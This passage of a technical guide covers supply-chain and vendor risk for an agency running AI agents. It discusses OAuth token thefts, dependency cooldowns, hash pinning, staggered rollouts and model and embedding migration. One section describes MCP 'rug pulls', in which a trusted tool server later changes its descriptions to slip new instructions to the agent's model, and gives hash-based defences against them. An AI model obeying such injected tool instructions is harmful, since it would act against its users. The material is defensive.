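A credential proxy protects only the keys that a team holds. Many teams connect their accounts to an outside platform, which keeps its own keys to those accounts. In August 2025 attackers exploited this arrangement through Drift, a chat assistant from the sales-software company Salesloft. Companies put Drift on their websites and connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. The connection used OAuth, a standard that lets one service act in another without the user's password. Drift stored a token from each customer.

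According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, then entered Drift's AWS environment and took customers' tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the thefts from Salesforce from 8 August to at least 18 August. The thieves exported large amounts of data and searched it for AWS keys, passwords and other credentials. Google estimated that the theft potentially exposed more than 700 organisations (The Hacker News, *Microsoft Maps Three Salesforce Attack Paths Tied to a Year of ShinyHunters*, 2026).

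Cloudflare's case shows how little a customer could do to stop the theft in time. The thieves first logged in on 12 August, studied the account for two days and copied the support cases on 17 August. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August, and Cloudflare learned it was affected on 23 August, six days after the export. Cloudflare found 104 API tokens in the stolen text, which customers had pasted into support requests. It replaced them all and found no sign of misuse. The thieves never breached Cloudflare's own infrastructure. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) explains that customers who connected Drift had extended their trust boundary into Salesloft's cloud, probably without thinking of it that way.

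Okta, which sells login software, also used Drift, and the thieves tried to use Okta's token too. According to the company's *The Salesloft incident* (2025), the attempt failed because Okta's Salesforce account accepted Drift's connection only from approved network addresses. CyberScoop contrasts Okta with Zscaler, another security company, which lost data to the same attackers. Okta has a commercial interest in telling this story, but the mechanism is simple. A vendor's servers usually connect from a known range of addresses, so a customer can reject a token sent from anywhere else. Some services can also bind a token cryptographically to the program that requested it. Many online services offer neither option, and neither helps if the attacker sends requests from the vendor's own servers.

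Changing a password does not revoke an OAuth token, as Trend Micro notes about an April 2026 breach at Vercel that began with a connected app from an AI analytics company. Ending the contract with a vendor may not revoke the token either. SpyCloud was no longer a Salesloft customer when thieves used its token, which apparently nobody had deactivated.

In a similar theft in June 2026, attackers entered Klue, a market-research platform, with an old key from an abandoned prototype, then added code that collected customers' tokens for services such as Salesforce, Google Drive and Slack. Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026) reports that Klue's first warning did not identify the affected customers. One of them, the security company Huntress, received an extortion email three days later.

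Platforms that connect agents to other services are an obvious target because they hold tokens for their customers. *The Composio Breach* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that in May 2026 thieves used a stolen token to get into the Gmail account of an employee at Composio, one such platform, and then took about 5,241 API keys and 5,001 GitHub tokens. The breach exposed GitHub tokens belonging to some users of Hyperagent, an agent platform that was a Composio customer, although the thieves did not enter Hyperagent's own systems (Hyperagent, *Composio Security Incident*). Composio (2026) gave developers until 23 May, two days after the announcement, to replace their API keys, and warned that live projects would otherwise stop working. In November three more hosted platforms disclosed hacks, according to *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026).

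If the agency connected all 60 client accounts through a platform like Composio, one breach there could expose all 20 clients, even if the agency used containers, proxies and allowlists. The agency could avoid that by holding the tokens itself. A small agency's vault is a less attractive target than a platform with thousands of customers, though the agency might take longer to notice a break-in.

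Where a platform is worth the risk, the agency should create a separate connection for each client, grant it the narrowest permissions the job allows and turn on address restrictions wherever the client's service supports them. It also needs a list of every token the platform holds, with instructions for revoking each one from the client's side, so that it can cut off the platform at the first rumour of a breach without waiting for confirmation. Cloudflare learned that it was affected only three days after the tokens were revoked, and the first warning to Klue's customers did not name anyone affected.

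## Controlling when new code and instructions get in

Credential proxies and allowlists limit what malicious code running in a cell can do. The agency can also control when new code arrives, but currently doesn't. Each time somebody rebuilds its container image, the build fetches the newest version of most packages, so a release that is ten minutes old can go straight to all 20 clients. Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) reports that half of the organisations Datadog examined used at least one dependency within a day of its release.

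An update passes through five steps on its way to a client, and the agency can put a control at each one.

| Step | Control | Attack it stops |
|---|---|---|
| A maintainer publishes a release on a registry | Cooldown, a minimum age for new releases | A poisoned release that somebody detects within days |
| An internal mirror copies the release | A list of approved packages | Packages with look-alike names |
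| The project records the version | Pinning to a cryptographic hash | A file or version label that an attacker changes after approval |
| The build installs the package | Install scripts switched off | Code that runs on the build machine during installation |
| The agency updates its clients | Staggered rollout | A bad release that got past the other controls, if somebody notices it in time |

### How long to wait after a release

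A cooldown would have blocked the attack on axios, a JavaScript library for making web requests that has over 100 million downloads a week. In March 2026 attackers posed as the founder of a real company and invited the lead maintainer to a convincing Slack workspace, then to a video meeting. A message in the meeting said that some of the maintainer's software was out of date. The maintainer installed the supposed update, which gave the attackers control of the maintainer's computer and npm account. Google attributes the attack to a North Korean group.

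According to the maintainer's timeline, which Solar Designer (2026) copied to a security mailing list, the first malicious release appeared at 00:21 UTC on 31 March. Outsiders detected the attack at about 01:00, around the time the attackers published a second release. Users reported the problem on the project's page, but the attackers used the maintainer's account to delete the reports. Another member of the project then contacted npm. Both releases were gone by 03:15, less than three hours after the first appeared, so a team with even a one-day cooldown on new releases would not have installed either.

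The timeline below compares other attacks with waits of one, three and seven days. Most of the times come from AWS's *Secure your npm and pip package updates in Amazon Linux* and from *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense*, a survey of 21 well-known incidents.

| Time since the malicious release | Attack discovered or removed by then | Cooldown that ends |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | TanStack, May 2026 | |
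| 93 minutes | Bitwarden's command-line tool, April 2026 | |
| About 2 hours | chalk and debug, September 2025 | |
| 2 hours 54 minutes | axios, March 2026 | |
| 4 to 5 hours | Nx, August 2025 | |
| Under 24 hours | node-ipc, May 2026 | |
| 1 day | | One-day |
| 1 to 2 days | Ultralytics, December 2024 | |
| 3 days | | Three-day |
| About 5 days | torchtriton, a dependency of PyTorch, December 2022 | |
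| 7 days | | Seven-day |
| About 5 weeks | XZ Utils, March 2024 | |
| About 2 months | event-stream, November 2018 | |

A one-day delay would have kept out the attacks from TanStack to node-ipc, as well as the poisoned LiteLLM, Agent Framework and Tensorlake releases. Longer delays also protect against a few compromises that take longer to discover. AWS recommends one day, while Tassio (2026), who studied how long it took to detect the malware in GitHub's advisory database, recommends eight. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, found that 64.3% of the general delays in popular projects were seven days. The agency seldom needs a new feature within a week, so a seven-day delay would cause it little inconvenience.

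### Counting the attacks a cooldown would have stopped

In November 2025 the software developer William Woodruff examined ten supply-chain attacks. Eight had lasted less than a week, so he concluded that a seven-day cooldown would have protected most users from them, and that a 14-day cooldown would have stopped all but one. *on dependency cooldowns* (2025), a reply to Woodruff, quotes these figures but argues that past cases can't show how well cooldowns would work if most teams used them. The attackers in the sample expected their targets to update quickly, and if most teams waited a week, attackers might write malware that stays quiet for longer.

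The survey of 21 incidents found that a seven-day wait would have blocked 11, shortened the exposure in two and done little about the other eight. Those 11 include Trivy, tj-actions and reviewdog, where the attackers redirected existing version labels to malicious code. Checking the age of a release would not catch this, so the count should be eight. Woodruff's ten also include tj-actions. But the survey also counts some incidents that no package setting could affect, such as Log4Shell, which was an ordinary bug, so the success rate among attacks that published a poisoned release is higher than eight in 21.

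Both samples include only detected attacks, so they are good evidence about fast, noisy thefts like the ones that hit LiteLLM and axios, but weak evidence about quieter attacks.

### Which tools can wait

Many tools added a cooldown setting between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Among JavaScript package managers, pnpm and Yarn added one in September 2025, Bun in October and npm in February 2026. Kochan announced in *pnpm 11.0* that pnpm now waits one day by default. npm's setting is off by default. Python's uv, pip and Poetry all have cooldown settings, and Ruby's Bundler gained one in June 2026. Rust's Cargo offers the setting only in experimental builds, and it is still under discussion for Go and PHP's Composer.

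Update tools can also enforce the wait. Dependabot, GitHub's tool, proposes new versions of dependencies to a project's maintainers. Since 14 July 2026 it has waited three days by default before proposing a new version, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). This helps teams whose package manager has no such setting, but it does not delay a developer who installs a package by hand.

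The settings are easy to get wrong because the tools use different units. pnpm and Bun both have a setting named `minimumReleaseAge`, but pnpm measures it in minutes and Bun in seconds. A team that copied pnpm's figure for seven days, 10,080, into Bun's configuration would wait only 2.8 hours, less time than the axios releases were live.

### Security fixes that cannot wait

A cooldown also delays security fixes. If a flaw in the agency's web framework becomes public on Monday and attackers start using it on Tuesday, a seven-day wait leaves all 20 clients exposed until the next Monday. Most tools therefore exempt security fixes. Dependabot proposes them immediately, and pnpm's audit command exempts the lowest version that fixes each vulnerable package it finds.

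The exemption should be as narrow as pnpm's. AWS publishes two sample scripts for installing urgent fixes. The Python script installs the version that the security advisory lists as fixed. The npm script turns off the waiting period and installs the newest release of each affected package, even if that release is compromised and was published that morning. AWS offers the scripts only as demonstrations, but teams tend to copy sample code.

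Attackers can also abuse exemptions from the waiting period. *on dependency cooldowns* describes how an attacker who controls a package could publish a malicious version, then report a vulnerability in the previous one so that users rush to upgrade. *Dependency cooldowns* (Schneider, 2026) recommends approving and recording each exemption, comparing the old and new code, and checking the package again when the normal wait would have ended. For critical flaws, it suggests assessing the fix within 24 hours and installing it within 72.

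Some practitioners think the delay does more harm than good. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security told ReversingLabs that development moves too quickly for teams to hold back every new dependency, and that a delay can itself create security problems. This objection is strongest for internet-facing software with a history of serious flaws. It matters less for the few hundred libraries deep in the agency's stack, because most of their updates fix nothing urgent.

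### Finding an attack without waiting for victims

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects on moral grounds that people who wait to install new releases rely on others to install the malware first and raise the alarm. If everybody waited seven days, the attack might surface on the eighth. The essay proposes that registries instead hold each new release in a queue, where scanners and volunteers can examine it before anyone can install it by default. Debian, a Linux distribution, already makes new packages wait two to ten days before they enter its testing version.

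Scanners can find malicious releases without anyone being compromised first. In *How we caught the Axios supply chain attack*, Desimone describes building one in an afternoon at the security company Elastic. It watches npm and PyPI for new releases of the 15,000 most downloaded packages. For each release, it downloads the old and new versions without running either, lists the differences and asks a language model whether they look malicious. Three days after Desimone built it, the tool flagged the compromised axios release, having raised no false alarms over the weekend.

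The trial lasted only one weekend, and Desimone had based the model's instructions on a single earlier attack, so the tool may do worse on unfamiliar malware. The axios attack also had victims, including one of Elastic's own machines. The company's security software was already raising alerts about it when Desimone contacted colleagues. Still, the tool identified the cause by reading the code, so it could have done the same even if every user had been waiting to install the release.

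Delaying the malware's start would not hide it from this kind of scanner, because the suspicious code is in the package from the first day. A bigger gap is that the tool ignores packages outside the top 15,000. Desimone's version ran on a laptop, and the agency could run the same comparison on its own few hundred packages while each release waits.

A patient attacker can still get through. The person behind the XZ Utils backdoor spent about two years earning the maintainer's trust before adding malicious code to the compression tool. The backdoor was public for about five weeks before someone investigating a slow system found it. A seven-day cooldown would not have stopped this backdoor or the cloned skills on skills.sh.

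### An approved mirror

An internal mirror is a server that keeps the agency's own copies of packages. Developers, build machines and agents install from the mirror, which fetches only packages on an approved list. This stops somebody from installing a look-alike package after mistyping a name. A cooldown would not stop this if the look-alike had been on the registry longer than the waiting period.

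The mirror also covers installs that project settings miss. The essay on free-riding points out that one `pip install litellm`, typed outside a project with a cooldown, could have fetched the poisoned release in March. An agent that decides mid-task that it needs a library can do the same. If a cell's egress allowlist includes the mirror but not the public registries, neither the operator nor the agent can bypass the controls.

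A mirror also keeps packages available after their authors withdraw them. npm lets authors remove a release within 72 hours of publishing it, and according to Tanaka and colleagues this was the original reason for cooldowns. The update tool Renovate added a cooldown in 2019 so that teams would not build on a release that might be removed.

The agency has to test that its cooldown still works behind the mirror. Schneider warns that pip needs to know when each file reached the registry, and that some mirrors do not pass this on, in which case pip installs the newest version without any warning. The agency can check for this problem by requesting a package published that morning. A mirror also needs the same patching and restricted access as any other exposed server, because it can become a way out of an otherwise isolated network, as incidents summarised by SC Media show.

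### Pinning to a hash

Once the agency has chosen a version from those a cooldown or mirror allows, pinning keeps it on that version. Many projects instead declare a range, such as any compatible release after 1.0.0, and each build takes the newest version in that range. A lockfile replaces the ranges with one exact version of every package, including the hundreds that the agency's chosen packages depend on. It also records a cryptographic hash of each file, so that any change to the contents can be detected. Some commands, such as `npm ci`, install exactly what the lockfile lists and stop if anything differs. Others update the lockfile as they go, so on a build machine they can install versions the agency did not choose.

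A version number alone doesn't guarantee which code you get, because whoever controls a GitHub project can move its version labels to different code, as the attackers did with Trivy. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) explains how the attackers hid the change. For each label, they took the project's latest code, replaced one file with malware, and copied the author's name, dates and description from the original release. The malware ran before the real scan, so users still saw the results they expected. The malicious labels in the main repository were live for about 12 hours.

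No cooldown would have helped, because the attackers could reach users of the old labels without publishing a new version. Dependabot's cooldown for this kind of component relies on the date recorded in the code's history, which the attackers had forged to look years old. A project that had pinned Trivy to the full hash of an earlier, clean copy would have kept running that copy.

However, a hash protects a team only if the code was clean when the team pinned it. In a LinkedIn post quoted by ReversingLabs, Varun Sharma of the security company StepSecurity wrote that update tools had proposed the hashes of Trivy's malicious code to some projects, and their maintainers had accepted them. Those projects kept leaking secrets at every run, although they had followed the usual advice. Schneider recommends software that checks whether a pinned hash belongs to a branch or release of the original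 project. Somebody should also read the changes before accepting a new hash.

Skills need pinning at two levels, their own files and the packages their scripts install. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by the security company SafeDep in which a skill's script names a package without a version. At review time the package is harmless or does not exist yet. Later the attacker publishes a malicious version, and the next run of the script downloads it. The skill's files never change, so their hashes still match. If the agency uses such a skill, it has to pin the packages in the script as well, or make the cell install them through the mirror.

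### Installing without running scripts

The axios attackers put their malware in a new dependency, plain-crypto-js, rather than in axios itself. npm automatically ran a script from that package after installing it. Package authors use these scripts for legitimate jobs, such as compiling code for the user's machine, but the scripts run with all the access of whoever started the install.

npm 12 no longer runs scripts from dependencies unless the project allows them. Gooding (2026), in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*, dates its general release to 8 July 2026. pnpm also asks for approval. The cost is a little work for each package that has to compile something. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that npm blocks those builds too, even if the package does not declare a script.

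A poisoned package can run when a program loads it, even with install scripts turned off. Attackers who compromised the Python package xinference in April 2026 put their code in the file that runs on every import, and the malware in LiteLLM ran when Python started. The agency should therefore build and test its image in a disposable container that holds no client credentials before deploying it.

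The operator's laptop also installs software. On 18 May 2026 attackers published a malicious version of Nx Console, a VS Code extension with over 2.2 million installs. It was public for 18 minutes, but editors that updated automatically in that time installed it. It collected password-vault contents, GitHub tokens and AWS keys, and the theft led to a breach of about 3,800 of GitHub's own repositories. Since June, VS Code has delayed automatic extension updates by two hours, except for those from publishers that Microsoft trusts. The agency could switch off automatic updates on any machine that can deploy to clients and review updates once a week.

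### Updating two clients first

After these checks the agency could still install a bad release. Updating two of the 20 cells first limits the harm to those two clients only if somebody discovers the problem before the agency updates the other 18. Writing $q$ for the chance of discovery during that wait, the expected number of exposed clients is

$$E = 2q + 20(1 - q) = 20 - 18q$$

This is 3.8 clients with a 90% chance of discovery and 11 with a 50% chance. If the agency updates the other cells an hour later without checking anything, $q$ is close to zero and the two-step rollout gives almost no protection.

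A cooldown lowers $q$ because releases that other people quickly find to be malicious never reach the first two cells. The remaining malware has gone undetected for more than a week, and outsiders are unlikely to find it in the next day or two. The agency has to rely on its own observations, such as a cell trying to contact an address outside its allowlist.

Staggering updates helps more with urgent fixes, which skip the cooldown. If the agency had exempted a new axios release from the cooldown and installed it in two cells at 01:00 on 31 March, it would have read about the attack before updating the other 18 clients the next morning. Those clients would have kept the old flaw for another day, but that delay is usually acceptable unless attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

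The accountancy practice should not be one of the first two clients to be updated. Better still, the agency could create a 21st cell for an invented client, with made-up records and keys that give no access, and update it a few days before the others. A malicious release would find nothing useful to steal there, and any attempt to use the keys would be a clear warning. For a shared component such as the model gateway, the agency can run the new release as a second copy that only the first cells use.

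### Tools and models that change after approval

All these controls depend on the agency having a copy of the code. It has no copy for hosted MCP servers or for remote connectors, through which an outside platform links agents to clients' accounts. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, calls it a "rug pull" when a server behaves well until people trust it and then changes.

An MCP server sends the agent each tool's name, description and accepted inputs. The model reads the description, so a new description can contain new instructions. According to *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026), the protocol lets a server announce that its tools have changed, but does not require the agent's software to ask the user to approve them again.

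Much of that software doesn't request new approval when a tool changes. *SchemaCaps* (2026) examined what happens when an approved tool begins to accept a wider range of inputs. The official MCP toolkit for Python sent the wider request. VS Code attaches each approval to the tool's name, so the approval still applies after the change. Claude Code's documentation describes rules that also match names. The documentation for Claude Desktop and Cursor does not cover this case.

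The agency can close part of this gap by pinning the definitions. ai-tool-guard's *MCP Drift Detection* shows how to store a hash of each approved definition and block the tool if the hash no longer matches. The interruptions should be manageable. *MCP Registry Description Drift* (2026) reports Bharti's finding that 3.32% of remote servers changed their descriptions within 30 days. At that rate, an agency with ten remote servers would have to review about four changes a year. Requiring review only when a tool accepts new inputs would interrupt people less, but in the SchemaCaps tests that rule missed seven changes that gave a tool more power.

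A stored hash of a tool's definition does not detect changes to the code behind it. A mail tool could start copying every message to a stranger while its name, description and inputs stayed the same. If the server's code is public, the agency can run its own pinned copy. Otherwise, the agency should give the server only the data and permissions that one client's task requires.

A hosted model is even harder to check because the agency cannot inspect it. Some vendors let customers request a dated version, which reduces unexpected changes, but the vendor still runs the model and decides how long to offer it. The agency can detect a change in behaviour by regularly running an evaluation set, its own stored test cases with known good answers. The tests will not reveal a change that affects only inputs they don't contain.

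## Making dependencies replaceable

If the evaluation set shows that a hosted model has started giving worse answers, the agency needs another model to move to. It also needs a replacement when a registry quarantines a package or a vendor announces a shutdown date.

A dependency is replaceable if the team can switch it off and run on a substitute within a stated time, with a known loss of quality. The agency might record that it can move its email agents to another vendor's model in four hours, that the substitute handles 3% fewer test emails correctly, and that it last tested the switch in October. An engineer on the blog Tech Trenches argues that somebody on every team should be able to say how long it takes to leave a vendor and when the team last tested doing so.

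The time limit for replacing a dependency depends on the kind of failure. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but it may give as little as two weeks for a preview model. A package compromise comes without notice. The agency therefore needs two time limits, one in weeks for planned replacements and one in hours for emergencies.

### What makes each layer replaceable

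The agency's code should reach each dependency through a small interface that the agency wrote. For the model, this can be a single function that takes the conversation and a list of tools, and returns either an answer or a request to use a tool. Only the code behind that function depends on the vendor. The interface should leave out features that only one vendor offers, such as keeping the conversation on the vendor's servers, because the agency would have to rebuild them when it left that vendor.

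Open standards make some dependencies easier to replace. A tool server that uses MCP can serve a different agent framework without changes. However, MCP standardises how a server offers its tools, but not the tools' names or inputs. If the agency swaps one mail server for another, a tool called `send_reply` may become `create_message`, and any prompt that mentions the old name will stop working. Skills are easy to move because they are mostly folders of text and scripts, but their instructions may rely on tools that another framework lacks.

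The agency should also store its prompts, conversation histories and test cases outside the vendor's platform. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it would end Agent Builder, its evaluation service and the storage of prompts on its platform on 30 November. It advised customers to move their prompts into their own code and their tests to a separate tool, Promptfoo. A team that relied on all three features had to move its agents and prompts at the same time as the tests it needed to check the move.

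| Layer | What makes it replaceable | What the agency still has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The agency's own interface, with prompts and test cases in its own files | Run the evaluation set and adjust prompts |
| Model gateway | A common request format in every cell | Move the provider keys |
| Agent framework | Tools behind MCP, and memory in the agency's own database | Settings, schedules and some prompts |
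| Packages | A few lines of the agency's code around each important package | Rewrite those lines |
| Skills | Plain folders that several frameworks can load | Test them with the new framework |
| MCP servers | The shared protocol | Tool names, inputs and permissions |
| Container image | A build recipe that works on another publisher's base image | Rebuild and test |
| Hosted platform | Standard containers, with copies of the data elsewhere | Logins, network rules and addresses |

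### Replacing a model step by step

Suppose the agency wants to move its email agents to another vendor's model.

1. It lists the models that meet its requirements for price, location and privacy, and drops any that cannot produce output in the format its code expects.
2. It runs the evaluation set on the old model and on each candidate, inside its own agent framework.
3. If a candidate fails some cases, the agency adjusts the prompt and runs the whole set again, because a change that fixes one case can break another.
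4. It gives the best candidate real emails without sending the replies. The old model continues to answer the customers.
5. It lets the candidate answer for two clients and compares errors, cost and response time with the other 18.
6. It moves the remaining clients and keeps the old connection for a week in case it has to go back.
7. It revokes the old vendor's keys, removes the vendor from the egress allowlists and asks it to delete any stored data.

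Engineers call the fourth step a shadow run. In *Wactorz* (2026), a system for agents that run on devices, each model has an active version and a shadow version, which receives the same inputs while nobody acts on its output. If the agency's agents correct stock records, the shadow copy needs read-only keys, or it will change each record a second time. The new vendor will also receive client data during the shadow run, so the agency has to check its client contracts first.

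In an emergency, the agency has to revoke the keys first and then move all 20 clients at once. The move is reasonably safe only if the agency has already tested the substitute. Running the evaluation set on a chosen substitute every month or so, even with no plan to move, keeps the record of how much quality would be lost by switching up to date.

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint, a software company, carried out a planned move of a question-answering service with 5.3 million chats a month off Claude 3 Haiku, which was close to retirement. Eleven models passed the company's checks on privacy, licensing and cost. Verint then rejected two that could not reliably produce the required format, three that were not clearly better than the old model on correctness, and one that was too slow. From the remaining five, it chose Qwen3-32B,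 which was cheaper than the old model and answered correctly about 10 percentage points more often on the company's own test questions. Qwen3-32B could not process files, so Verint added a second model, Nova 2 Lite, to do that. The company has had to replace models about once a year.

Practice and a fixed test routine can make it faster to replace a model. According to *Prompt Migration* (2025), Tursio needed a couple of months for its first move to a new model version. A routine of running tests, fixing the prompts that failed and retesting cut this to a couple of weeks. Kimberly Bloomston, chief product and technology officer at 6sense, which sells software for sales teams, said in IT Brew's *AI agents are making vendor switching messier* that the company's stored tests turn a model swap "from a leap of faith into a regression test".

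### How far to trust the test results

A small evaluation set gives only a rough figure for the loss of quality. If the old model passes a share $p_1$ of $n$ cases and the new one a share $p_2$, the standard error of the difference is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

With 100 cases and pass rates of 90% and 85%, the standard error of the difference is 4.7 percentage points, so the apparent five-point loss could easily be chance. Reducing the error to about 2.5 points takes roughly 350 cases. The formula treats the two sets of results as independent, but both models answer the same cases, so the true uncertainty is usually somewhat smaller.

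Automatic grading adds another error. Verint used a language model to grade the answers, and three people checked 146 of them by hand. On the company's own questions, the best automatic grader accepted 90.5% of the correct answers and 37.5% of the wrong ones. If a model's true share of correct answers is $c$, the grader reports

$$0.905\,c + 0.375\,(1 - c) = 0.375 + 0.53\,c$$

A true fall of ten points therefore appears as only about five. Casey and colleagues use the hand-checked sample to correct for this statistically. The agency can make a rough correction by grading about 100 answers by hand and dividing the measured difference by the gap between the two acceptance rates.

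The evaluation set should also test the rules an agent has to follow, such as refusing refunds above a limit. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) found that changing the model under an agent shifted its rule compliance by up to 3.3 points among three models that all complied more than 93% of the time. Even a small average drop in compliance may cost a client money if the agent breaks a refund rule more often. Mike Gualtieri of the research firm Forrester gave IT Brew the example of a pricing agent that reads the same prompt differently under a new model and sells 10,000 items at the wrong price.

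### Prompts and frameworks tuned to one model

Teams often improve a prompt by correcting one model's mistakes, and those corrections may not help another model. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested prompts optimised for one model on others, using 400 questions about whether one statement follows from another. Accuracy fell by 1.4% on average, and most changes were neutral or negative. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), models solved chess puzzles with prompts chosen for other models. Performance improved in 31 of 49 pairings, worsened in 16 and stayed the same in two. The prompt that most helped its own model made five other models worse.

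Verint's original prompt, by contrast, worked well with Nova 2 Lite. The company rewrote it by hand and with two automatic tools, but none of the new versions was clearly better. A prompt that mostly describes the task is probably easier to move between models than one full of corrections for a particular model.

The settings of an agent framework show the same split. *VERSE* (2026) tuned ten frameworks on coding tasks with one small model, and the average benefit was close to zero when another model replaced it. Fixes for errors that many models make, such as wrong quotation marks in shell commands, did carry over. But when *MemoHarness* (2026) tuned a framework with GPT-5.3-Codex, the pass rates of all six other models rose too, by 10 percentage points on average. The agency can keep model-specific corrections in a separate file, so that it can test a new model with and without them.

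The framework also affects which model works best. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou et al., 2026) tested five models in four agent frameworks, plus two vendors' own frameworks, on three sets of tasks. On 63 hard command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 in OpenHands and GPT-6 Astra solved 31. In another framework, PI, Claude solved 19 and GPT solved 38. GPT cost $4.66 per task in PI and $19.94 in a third framework, where it solved fewer tasks.

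Much of the difference came from how each framework handled errors. OpenHands stops a run after the same action has failed several times. This ended 48 runs in which Kimi K3 kept sending the same incomplete edit command. PI sets no time limit on shell commands by default, so 34 runs hung on a command that never finished. A public ranking of models is therefore a poor guide to which one will work best in the agency's own framework.

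Some models' performance depends much less on the framework than others'. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 passed 92% of tasks in Claude Code and 70% in Codex, while GLM-5.1 passed about 78 or 79% in each of four frameworks. A team that expects to change frameworks might accept GLM's lower best score in return for its stability. Compliance can also vary with the framework. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on banking conduct rules, and qwen3.8-flash-next ranked first when a reviewing step checked its work (93.6% compliance) and last when it had to search for the policy itself (82.1%).

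Fine-tuned models are even harder to move. A customer makes one by using its own examples to train a vendor's model further, and the result usually stays on the vendor's servers. OpenAI retires fine-tuned versions together with the model they came from, and from 6 January 2027 even existing customers cannot start new fine-tuning jobs there. On the forum page *Deprecation notice* (2026), a developer pleaded with OpenAI to keep older fine-tuned models that customers had spent a lot of time adjusting. The agency can keep its training examples and use them elsewhere, but it would have to repeat the training and testing. It would be simpler not to fine-tune, or to fine-tune a model whose files the agency can download and keep.

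### Memory that another model wrote

Agents that work for a client over months build up memory, and a replacement model has to use what the old one wrote. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) tested this with two small models, Llama and Qwen, on 48 invented histories with 160 questions each. Qwen answered 47% of the questions correctly from its own notes and 34% from Llama's. Llama improved from 38% with its own notes to 48% with Qwen's, which had kept more of the facts.

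When the models instead filled in records with fixed fields, such as project, deadline and date, accuracy changed by less than 0.2 points whichever model had written them. The fields matched the test questions closely, so the result may be less clear-cut in practice. Still, the agency can store each client's opening hours, refund limits and suppliers in records with fixed fields instead of free-form notes.

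Repairing the notes by rewriting them without the original history never brought a model back to 90% of its normal accuracy, because the missing facts could not be recovered. With the original history, Qwen succeeded in 34 of 48 cases, at a median cost of about $0.76 each, while Llama hit its output length limit every time. Keeping the history makes a repair possible, but it also gives an attacker more personal data to steal, so the agency should encrypt it, limit access and set a deletion date.

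A replacement model that receives the full history of a task can pick up the previous model's bad habits along with the facts. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, switched models partway through shopping, travel and search tasks. A stronger model that inherited a weaker one's full history began to behave like it, for example by checking its work less often. In one pairing, the stronger model completed 24% of the remaining tasks with the full history and 30% with summaries of it, both below its rate with its own history. When the switch was to a weaker model, the full history worked better, with 29% completed against 15% with summaries.

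When the agency upgrades its model, it should therefore give the new model fixed records and short summaries, and keep the full history in storage for repairs. If an emergency forces it to switch to a weaker model, it should give that model the full history.

### Embeddings and the mistaken shutdown notice

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. To make a client's documents searchable, a team runs each one through an embedding model and stores the embeddings in an index. The same model then embeds each question, and the system returns the documents with the closest embeddings. Embeddings from different models are not comparable, so if questions and documents are embedded with different models, the system will still return results, but they will be close to random.

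On 22 April 2026 OpenAI emailed its customers a list of models it would shut down, which mistakenly included text-embedding-3-small with an end date of 23 October. The engineer at Tech Trenches, who ran search systems covering millions of documents on this model for dozens of clients, began counting how many clients to call. Other developers asked OpenAI to publish the model so that they could keep running it, according to *Open Sourcing text-embedding-3-small after deprecation* (2026). OpenAI corrected the mistake the same day.

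The engineer calculated that embedding every document again, rebuilding the indexes and testing the search for each client would have taken weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. At the model's price of two cents per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), embedding five million documents of 1,000 tokens each would cost $100, so most of the expense must have been people's time. A team can reduce that time in advance by keeping the original documents, a tested script for embedding them and a set of questions with known answers.

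One shortcut, *Drift-Adapter* (2025), trains a small program to translate the new model's embeddings into the old model's, so that the new model can search an old index. *When the Bill Falls* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five kinds of translation and other shortcuts on 27 pairs of embedding models. In one typical upgrade, the old model put 83% of the relevant documents in its first ten results and the new model 88%. With the best translation, the figure was only about 56%. Translation beat the old model in just one pair, where both models came from the same family, and the gain was too small to matter.

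Another method retrieves candidates from the old index and ranks them with the new model. In the same upgrade, it came within a quarter of a point of the new model's results after re-embedding 26% of the documents. But with any method, the team has to re-embed all the documents before it can retire the old index, so this one only spreads out the work.

These comparisons assume that the old model still runs. If the vendor switched it off overnight, nobody could embed new questions with it, and the candidate method would fail too. Translation would still work, because the team's own index holds the old embeddings and a new model can embed a sample of the documents for comparison. Finding 56% of the relevant documents is poor, but far better than having no search during a rebuild.

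The agency's collections are small enough to re-index in full. It should build the new index beside the old one and switch only when the new one is complete. Goyal and Ray tested a half-converted index, using two versions of one embedding model. Full conversion raised the share of correct answers from 43% to 54%, while the half-converted index reached only 48%. The database reported no error because both versions produce lists of numbers of the same length. A longer-lasting solution is an embedding model whose files the agency can download, pin to a hash and run itself, since no vendor can switch it off.

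### The gateway as a shared weak point

A model gateway lets the agency change vendors by editing one line in a settings file, and many gateways can also switch to a second vendor automatically if the first stops responding. But because the gateway holds prompts and keys, an attacker who compromises it can reach all 20 of the agency's clients.

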